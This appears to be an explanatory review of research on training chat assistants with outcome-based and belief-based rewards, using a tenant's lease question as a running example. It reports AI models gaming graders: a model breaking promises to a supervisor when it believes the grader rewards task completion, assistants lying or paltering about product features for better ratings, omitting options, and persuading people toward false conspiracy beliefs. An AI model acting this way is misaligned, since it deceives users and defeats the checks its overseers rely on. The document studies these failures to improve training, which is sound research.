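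Gul and colleagues saw a clearer case of a judge being exploited when they trained their simulator against a fixed detector. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to fool the detector by writing longer messages in fewer turns. In the final tests, only 11% of its conversations fooled any of the three detectors, compared with 42% when training included no naturalness reward. A general-purpose language model did little better as the judge, with 14% or 25% depending on how it gave its verdict. When the detector was retrained every 25 steps, the figure was 72%. Developers could likewise retrain an assistant's judge, or test the assistant with simulators and judges not used in its training, but they would still need people to confirm the result.

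An assistant can pick up such tricks without knowing that a judge exists, because training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

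In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task. The version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless choices of programming style. Its choices changed much less over the run in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

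This is a reason for concern about dialogue, though the tests did not measure it there. They involved programming or falsifying reports, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. They note that a model trained with RLHF for chat might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation, while one trained on code might be less so there. Conversation-level training creates the same kind of conflict whenever the judge rewards something other than what the user wants, as could have happened when CollabLLM's judge gave marks for asking questions. Training with more varied simulators would discourage tricks that work on only one of them, but it would not discourage an assistant from working out what the judge rewards, since that helps with every simulator.

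The same method could test this in conversation. Researchers could teach one copy of an assistant that its grader rewards satisfying users while its developers want users to be accurately informed, and teach another copy the reverse. They could then see which copy tells the tenant that she may still owe rent.

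## Experiments that reward the outcome of the user's decision

A customer who rates an assistant at the end of a chat is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, a rating given after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the consequences.

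### The user's forecast and the simulated outcome

Let $s$ stand for the facts that determine how a choice turns out, such as which televisions have an 8K screen. After conversation $c$, the user gives these facts probabilities $b_c(s)$ and makes a choice $a_c$, which has utility $U(s,a_c)$. The foresight value is the utility the user expects:

$$F(c) = \sum_s b_c(s)\,U(s,a_c).$$

The hindsight value uses the probabilities $w(s)$ of a world model, the program that simulates the outcome:

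$$H(c) = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s,a_c).$$

The conversation affects $F$ by changing both what the user chooses and how good she expects that choice to be. It affects $H$ only through the choice, as long as the world model's probabilities do not depend on what the assistant said. The user misjudges what will happen next, unlike the raters Lang and colleagues describe, who misjudge what has already happened.

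Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on shopping. A customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement. Only the assistant can see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1. If the product has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

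In one example, the customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three has an 8K screen. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do. Suppose the customer is now 95% sure that the cheaper of those two has an 8K screen, and buys it. She expects a utility of $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. If the assistant had told her the truth, she would have bought nothing and expected 0, so she expects more utility after the lie than she would have after the truth. Her actual utility once the television arrives is −1.

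The world model can be wrong and still reward honesty. Suppose it gives the television a 30% chance of having an 8K screen. Buying it then scores $0.30 - 0.70 = -0.40$, which is worse than buying nothing, and the assistant can't raise the 30% by assuring the user that the screen is 8K. But if the world model's prompt included the conversation and the assurance raised its estimate, lying could be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

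This leaves some incentive to lie. If the world model estimated the chance at 70%, a purchase would score 0.40, and training would favour a false assurance that led to one. The assistant gains nothing from raising the customer's hopes alone, but it can still gain by steering her towards a choice the world model overrates. The rater also considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a pleasant manner may still raise the score.

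The simulation must also run long enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per period and each period counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, the events after period $N$ can change a comparison between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 3.1 after 10 periods and 0.05 after 50. The tenant's mistake would show within a month or two, but bad pension advice might take decades.

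### What the two kinds of rating taught

To create training data, Liang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B play a customer who consulted two shops' assistants and chose the better service, either straight after the conversations or after learning how each decision had turned out. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used PPO and DPO to train two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The experiment varied what the judge knew about the outcome, while both kinds of judgment covered the whole conversation.

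With simulated customers, Llama 2 trained by PPO on immediate ratings had an average utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings raised this to 0.18, or to 0.12 when Llama 2 itself served as the world model. A weak world model was therefore good enough in this shop, where the outcome was only whether a product had a certain feature.

*Machine Bullshit* examines how training on immediate ratings changed Llama 3's claims. When the assistant's table did not specify the feature the customer wanted, the rate at which the model claimed that the cheapest product had it rose from 21% before training to 85% afterwards. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. The model's internal probabilities suggest that it still largely tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them. After training, paltering (misleading with true statements) was associated with a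 larger loss of utility than unverified claims, which favours judging outcomes over fact-checking.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for shopping tasks with versions of Llama 3 trained by DPO on one kind of rating or the other. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received replies the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

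| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two assistants about equally at the end of the chat, but customers of the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average by buying nothing. Immediate ratings correlated with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not significantly in the other group. These ratings may therefore be informative about an honest assistant but not about one trained to maximize them.

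This evidence is strong but covers a narrow situation. The models were small and are now old, and people couldn't ask their own questions or challenge an answer. Each task had one firm requirement and an outcome that a program could check. The training judge was a language model. When Liang and colleagues compared it with groups of 30 people on ten scenarios, it agreed with the majority every time, but a judge that agrees with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

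The hindsight-trained assistant also learned to leave out useful information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant knew that two models had adjustable racks, one at \$950 and another at \$770, but it mentioned only the first and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, for a utility of $770/950 = 0.81$. In this version of the training, the rater learned whether the purchase met the requirement but not what the other products offered, so the missed saving could not lower the rating. Liang and colleagues call this a failure of partial hindsight. A rater who saw every product's features and price would notice the omission, but real customers seldom learn that much about products they didn't buy.

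### Good decisions without understanding

Even a complete account of the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the user understood her decision, because the outcome also depends on luck. Suppose the tenant moves out on the assistant's bad advice, and her landlord finds a new tenant the next day and asks her for nothing more. She would rate the advice highly and still believe that a month's notice ends a twelve-month lease. Or she might understand her lease, pay a fair sum to leave early for a new job, and then lose the job. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would reduce the effect of luck, but a real user experiences only one outcome.

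An assistant can also pick what the user wants by luck. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users, such as travellers, and rewards the assistant for recording the right choice. An assistant that commits to a choice before hearing any preferences can earn this reward only by guessing. Wrong choices were rare overall but far more common when the assistant committed this early. A correct guess earns the same reward as a choice based on what the traveller said they wanted.

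People can also make good decisions with an assistant's help and learn nothing from it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, and the program helped on the second. Its recommendations were always correct, but participants were told only that the program was right most of the time. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so going from 60% to 80% correct counts as 50%. The figures in brackets are for questions where the same people received no help and learned only whether their answers were right.

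| Help with the second question | Improvement with help | Improvement on the third question, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% (17%) | 21% (19%) |
| The same, after the person had made a first choice | 39% (11%) | 12% (16%) |
| Explanation only | 42% (16%) | 34% (14%) |

All three kinds of help improved the immediate decision, but only the explanation alone produced significantly more learning than no help. With the explanation alone, people had to work out for themselves what "avocados are a significant source of fat" implied about the two meals. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment and found the same result. A reward for the immediate decision would have favored all three designs over no help, including the two that did not significantly improve learning.

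The tenant could be in the same position. If the assistant had told her to negotiate with her landlord before giving notice, she might have avoided the debt without learning why, and made the same mistake with her next lease. Whether this matters depends on what she wants. Someone buying one television may be happy to know nothing about screens, but someone who will face the same decision again, or who has to recognize when advice doesn't apply, needs to understand the reason for it.

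Developers can reward a program for helping users learn, but learning is harder to improve than the accuracy of decisions. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes programs trained to choose among four types of assistance for people prescribing exercise. One program was rewarded for the accuracy of people's current decisions, and another for their accuracy on later test questions. In trials with 316 and 964 people, the program trained for accuracy reliably produced more accurate decisions. The program trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy-trained one only in the first trial, and only among those less inclined to effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak learning signal and partly to the fact that no type of assistance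 reliably taught people.

Helping students with practice problems sometimes conflicts with helping them learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A reward for correct practice answers would have favoured the help that left students less able to work alone.

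### Rewards from what real users do later

Since RLHS, some companies have begun to train on what their users do after a response. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding assistant on users' reactions, most of which arrive within an hour. In a test on live users, the assistant's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

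Unfortunately, the same training also taught the assistant to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the assistant was editing less and changed the reward. An outcome reward that doesn't penalize questions can teach an assistant to ask questions just to avoid the penalty for a bad edit.

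A user's next message is also evidence of how a response turned out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its response before and after it reads the user's reply. If the user complains, "I said YES or NO only", words that become less likely count against the response. This needs neither a rating nor a simulator, but it depends on users noticing the problem, and the tenant's next message, a request for a letter, showed no sign of that.

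A company that can follow its users can measure outcomes after longer delays. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour from conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. These behaviours included voicing an insight, complaining, and returning within a certain number of days. They combined the predictions into one score and used DPO to make the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring responses. In a live trial, the new version significantly increased the share of users who came back.

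Users who return have not necessarily improved, however. Zhu and colleagues could not measure changes in depression symptoms at this scale because too few people complete the questionnaires. They note that people have to return to benefit from treatment, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement. But people may also return because they have become dependent, or leave because they have recovered. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only for users' agreement achieved 95% of the full score's gain in predicted return. When policies were optimized for such signals, users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop in signs of distress as people disclosing less, and they included other signals in the final score to prevent this.

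Ratings given after a real outcome also correct only the mistakes that users recognize. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved much less often than average when they had acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a former partner a message it had drafted. They approved more often than average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Such cases were rare, and the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. But most of the users who had acted on a false belief still held it, in some cases after losing money or damaging a relationship. Asking them for a rating after the outcome would not have helped, because they had seen the outcome and still believed the assistant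 was right.

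## Proposals to reward what the user comes to believe

Someone who still believes bad advice after seeing its results will rate it well no matter when a company asks. A more direct method is to measure what people believe before and after a conversation, by asking them or having a model estimate it, and to reward the assistant for the gain in accuracy. For the tenant, a developer would ask how likely she thinks she is to owe rent after next month, and would have to know what her lease says to check her answers.

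### Scoring a belief

The belief score from the earlier example works here too, with 1 subtracted so that the best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. If a person gives a statement probability $p$, the score is $-(1-p)^2$ when the statement is true and $-p^2$ when it is false. If the tenant will in fact owe rent, and her confidence that she will rises from 30% to 80%, her score rises from −0.49 to −0.04 and the assistant's reward is the increase, 0.45.

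The squares are there for a reason. Suppose the score were simply the probability that a person gave to the truth. Someone who is 80% sure of a statement and admits it can expect $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, but by pretending to be certain they can expect 0.80. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a rule like this as an incentive to lie. Under the squared rule, someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$ can expect

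$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (p-q)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A scoring rule under which honesty does best is called proper.

The choice of scoring rule also matters for the assistant, because the assistant influences the belief that developers score. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that a local rule lets the tenant leave early. Under the squared scoring rule, its expected score is −0.21 if it leaves her 70% sure and −0.30 if it makes her certain, so it does better by passing on its doubt. Under the simple scoring rule, its expected score is 0.70 if it makes her certain and only 0.58 if it passes on its doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train a model's statements of its own confidence, which an assistant would need to get right before it could pass on its doubts.

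Several rules are proper, but they give different credit for the same change in belief. The logarithmic rule, $\log p$, gives as much credit for moving someone from 1% to 2% as from 40% to 80%. The squared rule gives 0.02 for the first change and 0.32 for the second.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) notes that every decision also has its own proper scoring rule, which scores a belief by the value of the action it leads to. Suppose the tenant will give notice unless she thinks it at least 50% likely that she will owe rent. Raising her estimate from 10% to 40% does not change what she does, but the squared rule gives 0.45 for it. Raising it from 40% to 60% stops her from giving notice, but the squared rule gives only 0.20. The hindsight value that Liang and colleagues reward works like a decision's own rule, so it also ignores false beliefs that do not affect the choice.

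People can report probabilities in the middle of a conversation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did so after each round of a debate, and a strictly proper rule was used to score their reports. Users who dislike percentages could answer in words. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) describes a way to score written answers with a language model, and proves that honest answers score best if the model reads them perfectly and the person either knows a fact or knows only how common each answer is. Real users often have half-formed beliefs that fit neither case.

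### Rewards based on a simulated reader or listener

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded single responses by what a reader could learn from them. They took trivia questions with known answers and had Llama 2 7B write a paragraph on the topic of each. A second model, acting as the reader, received the question and the paragraph and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

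The trained model began to write, for example, that it was 75% confident of one claim and unsure of another. Band and colleagues compared it with a copy trained only for factual correctness. Readers of the new model's paragraphs were about as accurate or more so, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. This held for both human and simulated readers, though people took part only in the tests. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions, which the training had not covered.

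Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew, so the score measures what a text conveys rather than what a person believes after reading it. A reader who set aside the tenant's false assumption about her lease would have found nothing wrong with the answer the tenant got.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, came closer to the full proposal, with a simulated listener in place of the user. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house that has five features, such as its size and whether it has a garage. A model estimates the buyer's beliefs $b$ before and after the conversation. If $\phi$ lists the true features and the seller speaks $n$ times, the measure is

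$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_{\text{after}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_{\text{before}}\rVert_1\Big),$$

where the bars mean the distances between belief and truth, added up over the features. Suppose the house is small, the buyer starts at even odds, and the seller's talk of "ample room" leaves the buyer 90% sure that it is large. The distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9, and if the seller spoke four times the measure is 0.1.

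Twenty people rated how deceptive the seller or adviser was in 60 conversations. Their ratings correlated with this measure at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to keep the measure low. These are the results on the house task, with the measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Success at the seller's task | How far the buyer was misled |
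|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by PPO to mislead less | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Misleading fell by 77.6% from the first row to the last. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in the seller's success, but that success fell by about a quarter. Some loss would be expected if the standard version had been winning viewings by misleading buyers. Imitating selected conversations halved the misleading with almost no loss of success, so part of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning.

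Two details of the formula would cause trouble in an ordinary assistant. Like the simple rule, it uses plain distance rather than squared distance, so an assistant that was unsure of the facts would gain by making the user certain. This did no harm here because the seller knew every feature of the house. The formula also divides by $n$, so a seller who misleads the buyer by a fixed amount scores better by talking longer.

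### Tutors trained on their students' answers

Tutoring offers a ready-made test of belief, because a tutor can set a problem and see whether the student solves it. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a maths lesson. A model of the student predicted the chance $y$ that the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o gave each message a mark $r$ for good teaching, covering accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. The combined score was

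$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r,$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B by DPO to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

The predicted chance of a correct student reply rose to 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors, while its marks for teaching stayed close to GPT-4o's. In one example, a student is struggling to work out the profit on strawberries that cost \$50 a dozen and sell for \$30 a half dozen. The human tutor tells the student to try again, and the predicted chance of a correct reply is 0.33. The trained tutor asks what \$50 divided by 2 is, and the chance is 0.84. That is a sensible next step, but it is also an easier question, and a reward for the next correct answer cannot distinguish whether the student has learned more or the tutor has made the question easier.

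Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, kept the question fixed. A simulated student tried the original problem again after the whole conversation, and the tutor's reward was the share of attempts that succeeded, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if any judge model found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly. With 500 problems held back for testing, the results were:

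| Tutor (Qwen2.5 7B) | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judges' approval only | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer, which the student could copy. A tutor rewarded only for the judges' approval helped the student less than the untrained tutor did. The most useful tutors were rewarded for the result and checked on how they achieved it.

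Telling the tenant that she will owe rent would help her, but a student who hears only that the answer is 5 learns almost nothing. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test on new problems. Neither team tried its tutor on real students.

### Rewarding what the assistant believes

The name "belief reward" also covers a different method. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After each reply, the program looks up the probability $b_t$ that the model itself gives to the correct word, and rewards the question by

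$$\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}.$$

If a reply raises that probability from 1% to 4%, the reward for the question is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, before weighting. The model also gets a reward for winning and small penalties for extra or repeated questions.

A model with four billion parameters, trained with ordinary rewards for whole games, found the word in 24.4% of test games. Adding the belief reward raised this to 33.7%, more than twice the rate of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The model trained with the belief reward also did better on tasks outside its training, such as finding out a user's preferences before giving advice.

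This method would help with half of the tenant's problem. If developers trained an assistant on conversations in which they knew the terms of the lease but the assistant did not, the assistant would earn a reward for asking "Is your lease for a fixed term?" because the reply would bring its beliefs closer to the truth. But the method scores only the assistant's beliefs, not the tenant's. The assistant could learn that she has a twelve-month lease, write the notice letter anyway, and keep the reward for asking.

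Developers also should not apply the same formula to users unchanged. Auzina and colleagues count every fall in belief as zero, which made training more stable. This is mostly harmless in a game, but with a user it would break the rule that gains and losses over a conversation add up to the overall change. An assistant could lower the tenant's belief in the truth from 40% to 20%, raise it back to 40%, and earn a reward of $\log 2$ for the recovery.

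No published experiment appears to have rewarded an assistant for making real people's beliefs more accurate. Researchers have built a reward from changes in real people's beliefs, but they did it to study persuasion.

### A reward for changing minds

The main objection to belief-based rewards is that they would train assistants to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training does. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In most conversations, the model had instructions to argue for a given side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

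The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a response would move the person's opinion. They then had other models write at least 12 candidate responses at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with GPT-4o's. With commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points.

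The loss of accuracy seems to have been a side effect. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the more claims they made, the more they tended to get wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

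This is good evidence against rewarding belief change itself, but weaker evidence against rewarding accuracy, because a proper scoring rule penalizes the assistant for moving people away from the truth. The statements were also political opinions, most of which no one could score as true or false.

Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated with the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the team asked again ten days and two months later and found no significant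 rebound. In September 2026, the team added a correction to their data archive that reduces the main analyses from 2,190 people to 2,044, but the drop of about 20% and its persistence remain. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

The same kind of conversation can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Participants rated the model that argued for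 the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger.

Ratings of the conversation would therefore have rewarded the wrong model, but a belief score would not have. For someone who starts with the average belief of 55% in a false theory, the model that argues against the theory raises the score from −0.30 to −0.18, while the model that argues for it lowers the score to −0.47.

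A score for what users come to believe can also catch persuasion towards false beliefs that fact-checking misses. In another of these experiments, the model had instructions to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims it made for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. But the model still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false, mostly with claims a fact-checker would pass.

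The rest of the objection concerns the assistant's methods. An assistant that convinces the tenant by inventing a statute gets the same score as one that shows her the end date in her lease, if both leave her equally sure of the truth. Training on this score therefore builds persuasive skill along with accuracy, and the skill remains if someone later changes what the assistant argues for. That skill may be considerable, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than expert persuaders.

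### Tests that persuasion alone would not pass

Defenders of belief-based rewards can make the test harder, for example by scoring only questions with answers that someone can check, such as what a lease says, and leaving out opinions. This is feasible on a large scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of claims, its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. But the assistant will still discuss questions that aren't scored, and nothing in the reward would stop it from using whatever methods worked on the scored ones.

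Developers could also test whether the user can apply what she learned to a new case. They might ask the tenant about a friend who is eight months into a two-year lease and also pays monthly. An assistant that had only told her "you will owe rent" would probably not have prepared her for this question. The test should also include a friend who really does rent month to month, or an assistant could pass by making her pessimistic about every tenancy. Attitudes can spread to new cases without any understanding of them. In the conspiracy experiments, arguing for one theory also raised belief in others, and arguing against one lowered belief in others.

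A delayed test would filter out beliefs that fade as soon as the conversation ends, but not all the effects of persuasion. In the political experiments, 36% to 42% of the original change in people's views remained a month after they talked to GPT-4o. The delay also means that the reward arrives weeks late, and that an assistant is penalized when users forget a good, true explanation it gave them.

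The most demanding test is whether users reject false claims from the same assistant. Suppose one user is 90% sure of everything the assistant tells her. Another checks the claims and ends up 80% sure of the true ones and 20% sure of the false ones. If every claim on the test is true, the trusting user scores −0.01 and the careful one −0.04, so the reward favours blind trust. If half the claims are false, the trusting user averages −0.41 and the careful one still scores −0.04. Under this test, an assistant would do better by telling the tenant where to look in her lease than by sounding authoritative.

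This test is difficult to run because someone has to mislead people on purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did so, then had the model admit the deception and rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is reassuring about the harm but less so about users' judgment, since the model had persuaded the same people in both directions, though they had also been told that it had misled them. Developers would need consenting volunteers and would have to avoid rewarding the assistant for writing the planted claims.

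None of these experiments trained an assistant on such tests, so it is unknown whether the tests would remain valid once a model was optimizing against them.

### Who writes the answer key

A proper score rewards the assistant for bringing users' beliefs into line with the answer key, even when the key is wrong. In the tenant's case, the lease settles most questions, but local law decides whether her landlord must look for a replacement tenant, so a key written for one city would mislead people in another. If the assistant can predict a mistake in the key, it scores higher by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. A blanket reward for lowering belief in the conspiracy theories would also have occasionally led people away from the truth, since an automated fact-check rated 91% of them false and 2% true, with the rest in between.

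Contested questions may have no agreed answer to score against. Developers could score only users' beliefs about the facts around a policy, such as its cost, and not their opinion of the policy. But the choice of facts can favour one side. A test that covers only a policy's costs rewards the assistant for teaching those and not the benefits. A company that chose such questions for all its users would have considerable influence over what they know about politics, even if every answer in the key were correct.

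Privacy is a problem because the score requires both the user's beliefs and the facts of their situation. For the tenant, this information includes her lease and her plans, and for others it could include a diagnosis or a religious doubt. Costello and colleagues removed free text, locations and exact times from their public data archive, but still warn that unusual combinations of answers could identify someone. Simulated users avoid this problem because their details are invented, but their beliefs are a model's guess at what a person would conclude.

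Many people also just want an answer. The tenant asked for a letter and might not want a quiz on tenancy law first, and someone who wants a paragraph translated has no belief that needs improving. An assistant trained to maximize gains in knowledge might turn every request into a lesson, unless the score covered only what the user needs for the decision and subtracted something for the user's time.

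Asking users questions before the conversation also changes the beliefs being measured. If a developer asks the tenant how sure she is that she rents month to month, she may check her lease, and the assistant will get credit for a change the question prompted. Developers can skip the first quiz when they compare conversations that start from the same beliefs. The quiz is useful when they compare different people, because without it an assistant gets credit for talking to users who already knew the answer.

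A developer could quiz a small sample of volunteers after their conversations and train a model to predict everyone else's scores, much as Hackenburg's team did with political opinions. This would spare most users the quiz, but it would also bring back a reward model, whose mistakes the assistant could learn to exploit.

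## Trials of what people know and decide after talking to an assistant

Researchers can measure what users know after a conversation even if no developer uses that measurement in training. They give people a problem with a known answer, let them talk to an already trained assistant, and then ask each person for an answer. These trials test the assistant and the person together. The largest medical trial measured knowledge immediately after one conversation, and trials of AI tutors have measured it after weeks or years of use.

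### Medical advice from three models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written cases. Each person chose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. The group without a model used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

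When the models read a whole case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose care about as well as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using a model named one, that ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

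People who used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who mostly searched the web. They were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, so a reward based on such recommendations would have favoured GPT-4o.

Like the tenant, people did not know which details mattered, so some information never reached the models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate when the models were given the whole case. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person whose case described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

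In another case, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and the model correctly sent that user to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Chance may explain part of the difference, but a question about how the headache began would have revealed the missing fact.

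Users also often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, twice as often as users named one afterwards. So in at least half of the conversations after which the user named no relevant condition, the model had mentioned one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users named at the end, 38.7% were on it, so users chose hardly better than by picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

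The two losses need different remedies. A rater who reads a single response can see whether it ranks its suggestions and explains how to tell them apart. Rewards based on the whole conversation might help more with drawing out the missing symptoms.

The participants were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they did not have. A real patient would have more at stake and could notice things a written case leaves out, so the exact percentages may not apply to real illness.

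### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient. They told it to act like someone without medical knowledge and to use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both higher rates than people achieved.

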